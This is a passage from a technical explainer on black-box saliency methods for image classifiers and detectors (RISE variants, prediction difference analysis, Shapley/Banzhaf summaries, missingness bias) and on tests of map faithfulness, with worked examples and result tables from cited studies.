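The researchers also asked 32 online workers to compare D-RISE maps from YOLOv3 and a smaller, less accurate version. For 242 objects that both detectors found correctly, workers preferred the better detector's map in 50.2% of responses and the other map in 27.4%. This shows that the better detector's maps looked more sensible to people, but the dot test is stronger evidence that the maps are faithful.

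### When a detector returns only final boxes

Many detectors drop proposals with low confidence before returning results, and use non-maximum suppression to remove boxes that overlap heavily with a more confident one. D-RISE works from the unfiltered proposals, so a user who sees only the final boxes and labels lacks much of the information the method needs.

In the dog example, suppose that a box's confidence is its objectness times its highest class probability, which gives 0.54 for proposal A and 0.67 for proposal B. If suppression applies across all classes, B removes A, the only box left in the right place is labeled "cat", and the mask's weight drops from 0.53 to 0. If suppression applies within each class, A remains. Its label matches, and only the boxes are left to compare, so the mask's weight is their overlap, 0.67. The weight therefore depends on a filter that the user may not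 know about.

The map still contains some information because the overlap varies from copy to copy. But it can't show a gradual loss of confidence in the class, and an object that the detector never reports has no map. If the service returns a confidence for each box, multiplying the overlap by that confidence recovers part of the missing information. Lowering the service's confidence threshold also helps, and XAITK-Saliency's tutorial sets it to 0.05.

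### Recolouring instead of blacking out

MC-RISE, or multi-colour RISE, keeps the class score but changes the masks. Ordinary RISE can show that a traffic sign's border matters, but not whether its colour matters. Hatakeyama and colleagues therefore paint the masked cells in one of five colours, chosen at random: red, green, blue, white or black. For each colour, the map shows

mean score with the pixel painted that colour − mean score with the pixel unchanged

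The signs are the reverse of those in debiased RISE, which measures the effect of keeping a pixel. Here a negative value means that painting over the pixel lowers the score. Comparing the five maps at one pixel gives the following readings:

| Values at the pixel | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Negative for every colour | The original shape or texture supports the class |
| Positive for every colour | The original shape or texture counts against the class |
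| Near zero for every colour | The pixel does not matter |
| Near zero for one colour, negative for others | The original colour matters, and is close to that one |
| Positive for one colour only | That colour would support the class, and the image lacks it |

In a sign with a white arrow, every colour gave negative values on the arrow, which suggests that the arrow's shape mattered. Around the edge of the sign, green and blue gave positive values, so the researchers concluded that a bluish colour there was important for the classification.

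They also used MC-RISE to investigate why a classifier labelled a "priority road" sign as "no vehicles". Painting the centre red strongly raised the score for "priority road", so they suggested that the photograph lacked red there, possibly because of overexposure. But priority road signs in Germany, where the photographs come from, have a yellow centre, and yellow was not among the five colours, so red may just have been the closest available substitute. Painting the centre yellow would test this.

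Extra colours also make the maps noisier. Hatakeyama and colleagues used 8,000 queries and masked half of the cells, so each pixel had each colour in about 800 copies of the image and was unchanged in about 4,000. If the scores vary equally in both cases, the error in each colour map is about 1.7 times that of a debiased RISE map from the same number of queries.

The researchers tested the maps with a deletion score, where lower is better, that paints each pixel in the colour expected to harm the prediction most. For ResNet50 on traffic signs, MC-RISE scored 0.020, RISE 0.063 and LIME 0.129. The gaps were much smaller on ImageNet photographs, where MC-RISE scored 0.098, RISE 0.105 and LIME 0.115. The test favours MC-RISE because it is the only one of the three that can choose a colour, but a larger lead on traffic signs makes sense, since colour matters more there.

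### Explaining an embedding

Some models turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, instead of assigning it to classes. Other software can use embeddings to search for similar images or sort images into groups. *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) explains an embedding by measuring how much it changes when parts of the image are masked. Each masked copy's score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the original image.

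Suppose the original embedding is (3, 4). A masked copy with the embedding (4, 3) has a similarity of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A copy with (5, 0) has a similarity of 0.60, so its mask probably hid something important. A copy with (0.3, 0.4) has a similarity of 1, because cosine similarity ignores the embedding's length. This works for a search engine that compares images by cosine similarity, but for software that uses the length, the score would miss changes in length that affect the result.

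The plain RISE formula is noisy when many masked copies have similarities close to 1, so the RELAX code divides each pixel's total by the sum of that pixel's own mask values. Wickstrøm and colleagues also bound the sampling error for the version that divides by the number of masks. By that bound, the 3,000 masks they used keep the error at a given pixel below about 0.03 with 99% probability. Keeping it below 0.01 with the same probability would take about 26,500 masks.

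The researchers tested RELAX on three versions of ResNet50, one trained with labels and two without. An embedding has no class, so they counted a hit if the map's highest point fell on any labelled object. RELAX scored 68% to 73% on PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled photographs, and 85% to 87% on MS-COCO. The best gradient method for each network scored 60% to 67% on PASCAL VOC and 76% to 83% on MS-COCO. The results table has no random baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the high MS-COCO score comes from objects filling much of the picture.

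RELAX also maps how much the similarity varies when a pixel is visible, which the researchers call uncertainty. Unlike sampling error, it does not shrink as the number of masks grows. Filtering the maps by setting the most variable pixels to zero improved a measure of faithfulness for two of the networks, from 18.3 to 23.6 and from 20.2 to 22.9, but lowered it for the third, from 21.3 to 18.3. When 13 people chose their preferred maps for ten images, the unfiltered maps got 79 of 130 votes and the filtered maps got 29.

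*A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) applies RELAX to a system that retrieves similar CT scans of the liver. The map shows which parts of a scan determine its embedding. A doctor may instead want to know why the system matched that scan with another. Comparing the embedding of each masked copy with that of the retrieved scan would answer that question, with no other change to the method.

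### Removing image tokens from a vision transformer

Masking leaves black or grey holes in an image whichever score is used, but vision transformers offer a way to avoid them. They cut an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each into a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch and its position. At that patch size, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 tokens. The later layers can work with any number of tokens, so a patch can be left out instead of masked.

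*Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, 2023) uses this property in a method called TIS. TIS removes tokens after the network has added their positions but before the first layer in which tokens influence one another. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, and the removed ones have no effect on the result, whereas a patch painted black still produces a token that can affect it. A network trained only on complete images may still respond oddly when given half of the tokens, but there are no false edges or patches of colour to distort its output.

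This requires more than black-box access because the user has to intervene between two steps of the model's computation. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) removes tokens in the same way and provides a modified transformer that accepts a list of tokens to drop.

TIS also needs the network's internal activations to make its masks. It collects the activations from every layer, groups similar patterns into 1,024 clusters, and turns each cluster into a mask that keeps the 98 tokens with the highest values. Each mask's score is the probability of the class. Like RELAX, TIS divides the weighted total for each patch by the number of masks that kept it. If the masks were drawn at random, the method would be closer to RISE and would no longer have to read activations, but it would still have to drop tokens inside the model.

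Englebert and colleagues compared TIS with RISE on two transformers, ViT and DeiT, using 5,000 ImageNet images and 4,000 masks for RISE. For the deletion and insertion scores below, they replaced missing pixels with the average colour.

| Measure | RISE, ViT | TIS, ViT | RISE, DeiT | TIS, DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest point in the object's box | 75.3% | 82.3% | 76.6% | 82.5% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
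| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) | 0.009 | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.162 |

TIS located objects better than RISE and had better deletion and insertion scores, with about a quarter of the queries, but RISE's maps changed much less when the image changed slightly. Because TIS differs from RISE in both its masks and how it removes patches, the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from avoiding holes in the image.

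TIS still gave good results with only 128 masks, and each query is faster because the network processes half as many tokens. That could help with large images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* lists the thousands of model runs needed per tissue slide among RISE's main practical constraints. TIS does not work directly on transformers that process patches in a hierarchy, such as Swin, and Englebert and colleagues tested it only on images.

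One of their examples shows that the choice of score matters regardless of how the patches are removed. ImageNet labels a photograph of a bird "kite", but the model gave "bald eagle" a probability of 0.998 and "kite" 0.0004. The map for "bald eagle" highlighted the bird, while the map for "kite" highlighted the background. The softmax can explain this, as it did for the bull mastiff's face, because hiding the bird lowers the probability of "bald eagle" and leaves more for the other classes. When the researchers used the scores before the softmax, the map for "kite" highlighted the bird, but the maps became less specific to each class.

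## Where the two methods disagree, and why

RISE and prediction difference analysis can give very different attributions for the same prediction. Such disagreement is common among attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods put the features in the same order. For RISE and prediction difference analysis, the three choices in Covert and colleagues' framework help to trace the causes:

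| Choice | RISE | Prediction difference analysis |
|---|---|---|
| How it removes a part | Sets it to zero | Averages over replacement values, which fit the nearby pixels in the image version |
| Which output it examines | The score for one class on one input | The same, usually converted to log odds |
| How it summarises the results | Mean score over many masks that keep the part | Fall in score when only that part is missing |

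The two methods explain nearly the same model output, so most of their disagreement comes from how they remove parts of the input and how they summarise the effects. Zeiler and Fergus's sliding grey square method replaces part of the image with a fixed colour, much as RISE does, but measures the effect of a single removal, as prediction difference analysis does.

In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, a shorter account of the framework, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note that the choices are interchangeable and that every unused combination is a viable new method. A user could therefore average over many masks, as in RISE, but fill the masked regions with realistic content. The two causes of disagreement can also be studied separately, starting with the summary.

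### Redundant evidence and jointly needed evidence

Suppose an input has three features, all equal to 1, and both methods remove a feature by setting it to 0. One model returns 1 if at least one of features 1 and 2 is present. Another returns 1 only if both are present. Neither model uses feature 3.

RISE, with a keep-probability of 0.5, averages the scores of the four masks that keep a given feature. In the first model, all four masks that keep feature 1 score 1. The masks that keep feature 3 score 1, 1, 1 and 0, because one of them hides both of the others. The full results, using plain differences in score, are:

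| Model and method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices, prediction difference analysis | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either suffices, RISE | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both needed, prediction difference analysis | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both needed, RISE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

RISE's values for feature 3 are the mean scores over all masks, the background level described earlier.

When either of two features is enough to produce the output, prediction difference analysis gives both a score of zero, as in the all-zero example from 2008. RISE finds both features, because half of the masks that hide one also hide the other. When both features are needed, prediction difference analysis gives each the full score of 1, and RISE also scores them above the background.

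In both models, though, features 1 and 2 exceed RISE's background by exactly 0.25, so a RISE map with the background subtracted can't show whether two regions duplicate each other or depend on each other. But if a region stands out in RISE and has a prediction difference near zero, another region may be able to take its place. Removing both regions at once tests this directly. In the first model, this drops the score from 1 to 0, even though removing either feature alone changes nothing.

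RISE has more trouble when many parts must appear together. If a model needs five cells to be visible, only one mask in 32 shows all five at p = 0.5. The mean score is then 1/16 when one of these cells is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and sampling noise can easily obscure a difference that small. Prediction difference analysis would give each of the five cells a value of 1.

### The Banzhaf value and the Shapley value

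Game theorists have studied a very similar problem, which is how to share the credit for a result among players who achieved it together. Covert and colleagues treat the features as the players. Let u(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are visible. If there are d features, the Banzhaf value of feature i is

Bᵢ = (1 / 2ᵈ⁻¹) · Σ ( u(S with i) − u(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. The measure comes from the study of voting, where it shows how often a voter's support changes the outcome.

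At p = 0.5, every binary mask is equally likely. The mean score with feature i visible, K, is therefore the sum of u(S with i) over all the sets, divided by 2ᵈ⁻¹. The mean score with it hidden, R, is the sum of u(S) divided by the same number. Subtracting one from the other gives

K − R = Bᵢ

The map that Hatakeyama and colleagues call debiased RISE thus estimates the Banzhaf value, apart from the effects of interpolating the masks. An ordinary RISE value at p = 0.5 is the mean score plus half the Banzhaf value.

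Covert and colleagues explained 256 predictions of a model that used 12 features from census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. The attributions from RISE's summary were much further from the rest than those from any other summary. The added mean score and the factor of one half explain this result, so it doesn't count against RISE. Covert and colleagues compared raw values, and these two differences would produce a large distance even if RISE and the Banzhaf value ranked every feature identically.

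The Shapley value shares out the credit differently. It gives equal total weight to each possible size of S, while the Banzhaf value gives equal weight to each set:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) · ( u(S with i) − u(S) )

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and ! denotes a factorial, such as 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The formula gives the average change in the score when feature i is revealed, taken over all orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

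Štrumbelj and Kononenko adopted the Shapley value to correct a flaw in single-feature removal. For the expression "1 OR 1", they average over both possible values of anything unknown. With neither value known, three of the four possible cases give 1, so the expected prediction is 3/4. Revealing either value raises it to 1, and revealing the other then adds nothing. Each value comes first in half of the orders, so it gets half of 1/4, or 1/8. If they had replaced unknown values with zeros, the prediction would have started at 0 and each value would have received 1/2.

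For the two three-feature models, the Banzhaf and Shapley values agree. Both give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, whether either feature suffices or both are needed. They diverge as the number of features grows. In the earlier example of six goldfish, the score is 0.9 if any fish is visible and 0 otherwise:

| Summary | Value of each fish | Total for six fish |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.028 | 0.17 |
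| Shapley value | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Each of the six fish changes the score only when the other five are hidden. That happens in one of the 32 combinations of the other fish, but if the fish are revealed in a random order, each comes first one time in six. The Shapley value averages over these orders, so it handles heavy redundancy better than an equal average over combinations. Shapley values also add up to the difference between the score with everything visible and the score with everything hidden, a property called efficiency.

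The Banzhaf value has a different advantage, which is that when a user merges two cells, the merged cell's value is the sum of the two original values. This matters for images because cell boundaries are arbitrary. Merging two of the fish gives a Banzhaf value of 0.056, twice the original 0.028, whereas their total Shapley value would fall from 0.30 to 0.18.

Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary, but they accept that which property is better may depend on the use. The Shapley value also usually takes more queries. Revealing 49 cells one at a time takes 50 queries for each random order, so 4,000 queries cover only 80 orders. Each of these queries helps measure at most two cells, whereas every query in RISE contributes to the estimates for all 49.

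### Saturation in image classifiers

Gu and Tresp argue that redundancy is widespread in image classification, where many visual features can support the same class. They took a photograph of two zebras, removed a zebra's head or part of a body, and ran five networks on what was left. The table shows the probability of "zebra" and, in brackets, the weight of evidence in bits, calculated from the published probabilities. A positive weight means the missing part counted as evidence for "zebra".

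| Network | Whole photograph | Head removed | Part of a body removed | Another part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.9999 | 0.9999 (0) | 0.9999 (0) | 0.9999 (0) |
| VGG16 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 (2.32) | 0.9999 (0) | 0.9997 (1.58) |
| Inception-v3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 (0) | 0.9999 (0) | 0.9999 (0) |
| ResNet | 0.9985 | 0.9987 (−0.21) | 0.9975 (0.74) | 0.9987 (−0.21) |
| DenseNet | 0.9805 | 0.9711 (0.58) | 0.9900 (−0.98) | 0.9873 (−0.63) |

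Every probability changed by less than 0.01. Gu and Tresp got the same result when they filled the gaps with noise, and concluded that prediction difference analysis does not work here.

Part of the problem is that they measure the difference in probability, while Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko recommend weight of evidence. For VGG16, removing the head lowered the probability by only 0.0004, but it cut the odds from 9,999:1 to 1,999:1. That is a change of about 2.3 bits in weight of evidence, which would show up clearly on a map.

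Switching to log odds helps much less than it appears to. With ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, the Laplace correction would reduce the 2.3 bits to about 0.5. Four decimal places are also too few for scores this close to 1. If the published figures are rounded, the uncorrected weight for VGG16 could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.5 bits, and the effects reported as zero for AlexNet and Inception-v3 could be as large as 1.6 bits in either direction. DenseNet became more confident when part of a zebra's body was missing, and using log odds makes that misleading result look larger.

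Gu and Tresp also repeated the analysis on the logits. Removing the softmax did not always prevent saturation, which still occurred in Inception-v3 and ResNet. The objection about scale therefore doesn't refute their claim that saturation occurs in modern networks, although one photograph isn't enough to establish how common it is.

Saturation can also make a map highlight the wrong part of the picture. In one of Gu and Tresp's maps, prediction difference analysis marked grass as evidence for "tiger". They suggest that removing part of the tiger hardly changed the score, so a small drop from removing some background stood out.

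### Scoring each patch alone

Gu and Tresp's remedy, contextual prediction difference analysis, keeps one patch and discards everything else. It cuts out the patch, enlarges it to the size the network expects and runs the network on it. The difference from the full image's score measures how much the rest of the image, the context, adds:

R(all but j) = f(whole image) − f(patch j alone)

The method divides this amount equally among the patches in the context. With n patches, the relevance of patch i is the total of the shares it receives:

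rᵢ = Σ R(all but j) / (n − 1), for every j other than i

In the model where either feature suffices, features 1 and 2 each score 1 alone and feature 3 scores 0. So the contexts of features 1 and 2 add nothing, while the context of feature 3 adds 1. Splitting that 1 equally between features 1 and 2 gives the three features 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is what the user would want.

The model that needs both features defeats the method. No feature scores anything alone, so each of the three contexts adds 1 and the result is 1, 1 and 1. The irrelevant feature gets as much credit as the two essential ones. Rearranging the formula shows why:

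rᵢ = constant + f(patch i alone) / (n − 1)

The constant is the same for every patch, so the patches fall in the same order as the scores they get on their own, as Gu and Tresp acknowledge. Evidence that works only in combination cannot affect that order. Gu and Tresp chose the longer formula because the score a patch gets on its own can never be negative. In their version, the context counts as evidence against the class if the patch alone scores higher than the whole image.

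Gu and Tresp compared contextual maps with maps from LIME and ordinary prediction difference analysis on 1,000 validation images, using VGG16. They covered the highest point of each map with a 9 by 9 patch of average colour and measured the change in the log odds of the class. Covering the contextual map's peak reduced the log odds more, on average, than covering the peak of either other map. The test measured log odds, but the maps from prediction difference analysis used plain probability differences, so maps based on weight of evidence might have done better.

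The contextual method was also faster, taking 43 seconds per image on VGG16 compared with nearly 87 minutes for the original method. Across the five networks, it was 115 to 122 times as fast on the same GPU. Much of the speedup came from its stride of five pixels, which the original method could also use. If both methods use the same stride and the original uses ten replacements per patch, the contextual method needs a tenth as many queries.

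Using enlarged patches works only if the classifier can recognise them. Gu and Tresp used patches about 20 pixels wide and enlarged them about 11 times. They cut the patches from the original, higher-resolution photograph to avoid blur. A classifier trained on objects of one size in a fixed position, such as centred handwritten digits, is unsuitable.

RISE's keep-probability p connects these approaches. With binary masks, the mean score with feature 1 visible minus the mean with it hidden is 1 − p if either feature suffices and p if both are needed:

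| Keep-probability | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Close to 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the keep-probability p is close to 0, the difference K − R measures what a feature does alone, as the contextual method does. When p is close to 1, it measures the effect of removing only that feature, as prediction difference analysis does. Its average over p from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value. A user can therefore look for redundancy by running RISE at a low and a high p and comparing K − R in the two maps. A difference that shrinks as p rises suggests that other regions can replace the feature, while one that grows suggests that the feature depends on them.

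### When removing a part adds something

So far, we have considered only the information lost when a feature is removed. In photographs, the masked area can also affect the prediction. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, by Jain, Salman and colleagues, calls this missingness bias.

One example in the paper is a photograph of a flatworm. The researchers blacked out the patches most important to the prediction, the least important ones, or a random selection. ResNet-50 misclassified the image each time, with labels such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". After random masking, the black squares make the image look rather like a crossword. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, the researchers dropped the corresponding tokens instead of painting the patches black, and the model classified the image as "flatworm" or "sea slug".

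The pattern held across many ImageNet photographs divided into 16 by 16 pixel patches. When the researchers blacked out a random half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Blacking out a quarter was enough to make its predictions largely unrelated to the original content. They also changed quickly when the least important patches were removed first, which suggests that the black squares caused the change rather than the loss of useful information. When tokens were dropped instead, the transformer's predictions remained spread across the classes and related to the picture.

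The researchers then measured how this affects LIME, which also hides random sets of regions. They explained the same predictions with eight replacement colours and compared the features that LIME ranked highest. For ResNet-50, explanations made with two different colours agreed little more than random explanations would. In another test on ResNet-50, blacking out the regions LIME ranked highest changed the network's prediction about as quickly as blacking out random regions did.

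RISE is vulnerable to the same problem because it typically hides half the image. Its soft-edged masks may reduce the effect, but they still leave large dark areas. The masks are also random, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that removing pixels at random can change a classification more than removing them in an orderly way, because the scattered pattern gives the model something new to respond to.

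Missingness bias changes the order of cells in a RISE map when holes do more harm in some places than in others. If hiding any cell lowers the score by the same amount, every cell's importance rises equally and the order stays the same. A black square stands out against a bright sky but changes nothing on a black background. Covert and colleagues give an example from handwritten digits, where an open gap at the top separates a 4 from a 9. The gap is already black, so setting it to zero has no effect, and the map cannot show that it matters.

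Prediction difference analysis alters much less of the picture than RISE, since a 10 by 10 patch covers only 0.2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. But a small artefact can still dominate its map if the prediction is saturated. Suppose again that either of two features suffices, and that hiding the irrelevant third feature leaves a dark shape that lowers the score by a fifth. Replacing one feature at a time with zeros lowers the score by 0, 0 and 0.2, so only the irrelevant feature stands out. With RISE at p = 0.5, the differences between the mean scores with each feature visible and hidden are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.15. The artefact affects RISE too, but the two relevant features still rank highest because RISE also measures the effect of the real evidence. Such an artefact could explain the grass in Gu and Tresp's map of the tiger.

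Jain and colleagues found that training ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out greatly reduced its bias. This is a good option for a developer who hasn't deployed the model yet. If the model is already in use, retraining would mean explaining a different network from the deployed one. Dropping tokens needs no retraining, but it works only with transformers.

### Should the replacement be realistic?

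Another way to avoid strange inputs is to replace the removed parts with realistic values, which several models described in the previous sections can generate. But researchers disagree about whether the replacements should follow the data distribution.

A classifier estimates the probability of a class given the whole input. Covert and colleagues argue that when some features are missing, its output should still be a valid probability given the features that remain. They prove that, for a given distribution of data, the only way to meet this condition is to average the model's output over the missing values, weighted by how likely each is given the remaining features. Setting the missing features to zero meets the condition only for an imaginary distribution in which those features are always zero. If the classifier is accurate, averaging in this way also lets the user read the attributions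 as amounts of information about the class.

Such explanations also have some support in psychology. When people imagine how a bad outcome might have been different, they tend to replace surprising events with more likely ones. This may make the explanations feel natural, but it isn't evidence that they describe a model correctly.

The argument against realistic removal is that it can make a feature look important even though the model does not use it, as Covert and colleagues concede. They cite Janzing and colleagues among those who prefer, on causal grounds, to intervene on the inputs directly. The model is a computer program that accepts any combination of inputs, and its responses to unlikely combinations are still facts about what it computes.

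A small table of data shows what is at stake. Suppose a model's output is simply the value in column A, which is 0 or 1 equally often. Column B is an exact copy of A, but the model ignores it. For a row with 1 in both columns, the attributions are:

| Summary and column | Replacement ignores the other column | Replacement fits the other column |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal, A | 0.5 | 0 |
| Single removal, B | 0 | 0 |
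| Many removals at p = 0.5, A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Many removals at p = 0.5, B | 0 | 0.25 |

The rows for many removals show the mean score with the column visible minus the mean with it hidden. With realistic replacements, the unused column B gets half the credit, because it reveals what was in A whenever A is hidden. Critics object to this fault, which arises only when a method removes several features together. Prediction difference analysis never credits a feature that the model ignores, because changing that feature alone doesn't change the output. Instead, it fails to credit a feature that the model does use, giving column A zero even though the model uses nothing else.

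Whether the credit for B is a mistake depends on the purpose of the explanation. Suppose A is an applicant's postcode and B is their ethnic group, which is closely related to A. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the program uses would call the credit for B an error, but someone investigating discrimination might consider it the most important finding. Covert and colleagues recommend realistic removal for detecting this kind of bias, and suggest other approaches for users interested in how the model calculates its output. Their proof is sound, but it applies only if one wants the output with missing features to be a probability. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

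The choice sometimes matters less in practice than in theory. In the census experiment, drawing replacements from real rows gave nearly identical results whether the researchers took all the missing features' values from the same row or drew each one separately. Both sets of results were also fairly close to those from a method that approximates realistic removal more faithfully. Fixed default values gave very different explanations.

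A test on images of handwritten digits separates the effect of how features are removed from the effect of how the results are summarized. Covert and colleagues explained a network's loss, a measure of its error, and then removed features in order of claimed importance. The score measures how much the error rose, so higher is better. To remove features realistically, they used a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the original's predictions when features are missing.

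| Removal | Single removal | Mean when visible, as in RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 4.80 | 9.51 |
| Surrogate | 1.49 | 2.91 |

The test replaced features with zeros, so it favours the top row. The comparison between the columns is fairer, and RISE's summary scored about twice as high with either kind of removal. Single removal did worst with the surrogate because each missing feature was easy to infer from the rest. Removing it had almost no effect, so the map was mostly noise. Zintgraf and colleagues' version of prediction difference analysis makes the same combination of choices, although withholding patches instead of single pixels reduces the problem.

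### Which method suits which question

| Question | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|
| Which regions support this class, including regions that duplicate one another? | RISE with a keep-probability below 0.5 |
| Which single part can this prediction not do without? | Prediction difference analysis |
| What does this value add to what the other features already reveal? | Prediction difference analysis with realistic replacements |
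| Which inputs does the model's calculation use? | Many joint removals with replacements that ignore the remaining features |
| Are two regions redundant or jointly needed? | Both methods, followed by removing the two regions together |

RISE is the safer choice for a medical scan with two tumours, either of which would be enough for the diagnosis, because prediction difference analysis could leave both unmarked. Prediction difference analysis suits a loan application with twenty entries when an applicant wants to know which entry made the most difference with everything else unchanged. It measures this directly, without sampling noise, in a few hundred queries.

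For most photographs, it makes sense to start with RISE, which needs far fewer queries, and follow up with single removals. A user could take the ten most prominent regions in the RISE map, remove each one alone, and then remove each of the 45 possible pairs. With ten replacements per removal, this adds 550 queries. If removing a pair lowers the score much more than the two separate removals combined, the two regions are probably redundant with each other.

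## Testing whether an importance map is faithful to the model

An importance map is faithful if the pixels it ranks highest are the ones the model's score depends on. A map can look convincing without being faithful. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* gives an extreme example from wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon disc are defective. The researchers explained one network with Grad-CAM, a white-box method, and got smooth, plausible red patches. When they viewed the heatmaps without the wafer images underneath, nearly the same red patch appeared in the upper left corner for all nine classes.

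Tests of faithfulness change the image in the places the map picks out and measure how the model's score changes. As the example of the car on the road showed, a map's agreement with a person's view of what matters does not establish that it is faithful, and such agreement can even mislead an auditor. In another example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a classifier detects cows by the grass around them. A method that always marked the cow would match people's expectations perfectly but hide the classifier's reliance on grass.

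### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such tests along with RISE. The deletion test removes pixels in order of claimed importance:

1. Rank the pixels from highest to lowest.
2. Query the model on the full image and record the score.
3. Set the next batch of pixels in the ranking to a constant value, such as zero, and query again.
4. Repeat until no pixels remain.
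5. Plot the score against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, most important first. If the map is right, the score drops early and the area under the score curve is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area. When the score is a probability, both areas lie between 0 and 1, and each is the average score over the run.

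The three-cell image from earlier gives a curve short enough to compute by hand. The score is 0.9 with cells 1 and 2 visible, 0.4 with cell 1 but not cell 2, and 0.1 otherwise. The correct order of importance is 1, 2, 3. Deleting in that order gives scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Each step covers a third of the horizontal axis, and the area under a step is its width times the mean of its two end points:

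⅓ × (0.9 + 0.1)/2 + ⅓ × (0.1 + 0.1)/2 + ⅓ × (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.233

The table compares this order with others, using zeros as the replacement in both tests.

| Order | Deletion curve | Deletion score | Insertion curve | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.600 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.433 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.233 |
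| Mean of all six orders | – | 0.389 | – | 0.389 |

The second row is the mistaken order that RISE produced from six random masks. The insertion score reveals the mistake, but the deletion score does not, because removing cell 1 already lowers the model's score to its minimum, after which the order of the other cells doesn't matter. In a real image, the deletion score likewise does not reveal errors among pixels removed after the prediction has collapsed, so it is best to report both scores.

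The table also shows that when both tests use the same replacement, the insertion score of any order equals the deletion score of the reverse order. Random maps therefore get the same average score on both tests. The wafer researchers used zeros for both, and random pixel orders scored 0.48 to 0.51 on deletion and 0.45 to 0.49 on insertion. A deletion score of 0.45 is hard to interpret without a baseline like this.

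Both tests use only the order of the pixels by importance in the map. Doubling every value or subtracting the background level doesn't change the result, so a good result does not show that the values are the right size or that a negative region counts against the class. To test a negative region, a user can remove its pixels first and check that the class score rises.

### The pointing game

The pointing game compares a map with a box that a person has drawn around the object. The map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the box and a miss otherwise. The accuracy for each class is the share of hits, and the final score is the mean over the classes. With 8 hits out of 10 for dogs and 3 out of 6 for cats, the final score is (80% + 50%)/2 = 65%.

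Petsiuk and colleagues included this test for completeness and warn that high accuracy may not reflect what causes the network's decision. The test is also easy to pass. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the average box covered 59% of the image, so a randomly placed point landed inside about 61% of the time. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 92%.

The same benchmark used a stricter version of the pointing game, which measures how much of a map's total value falls within the object's exact outline. The random level drops to 0.18. Grad-CAM scored perfectly in the ordinary pointing game on three networks, but only 0.51 to 0.60 on the stricter test. The researchers did not run the stricter test on RISE. Anyone who does should first subtract the map's background level. Suppose an object fills 18% of the image and a RISE map has the value 0.55 everywhere on the object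 and 0.375 everywhere else. The map traces the object perfectly, but only 24% of its total value is inside the outline.

### RISE's results in 2018

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with three other methods on ImageNet's validation images. Lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
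| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE came first in every column. Its lead over LIME on VGG16's deletion score was only 0.0034, and RISE's score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 between runs. The other leads were clearer, but RISE also queried the model far more often. On ResNet50 it used 8,000 masks, while LIME used 1,000 samples. The sliding window was 64 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time, which allows only 441 positions inside the image. The table therefore can't show how the methods would compare with the same number of queries.

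In the pointing game, RISE scored highest on VGG16 but not on ResNet50. The comparison included the two strongest white-box methods, CAM and c-MWP. CAM uses the network's last layer of feature maps and only works with certain network designs, while c-MWP traces the prediction backwards through the network.

| Method | VGG16, PASCAL VOC | VGG16, MS-COCO | ResNet50, PASCAL VOC | ResNet50, MS-COCO |
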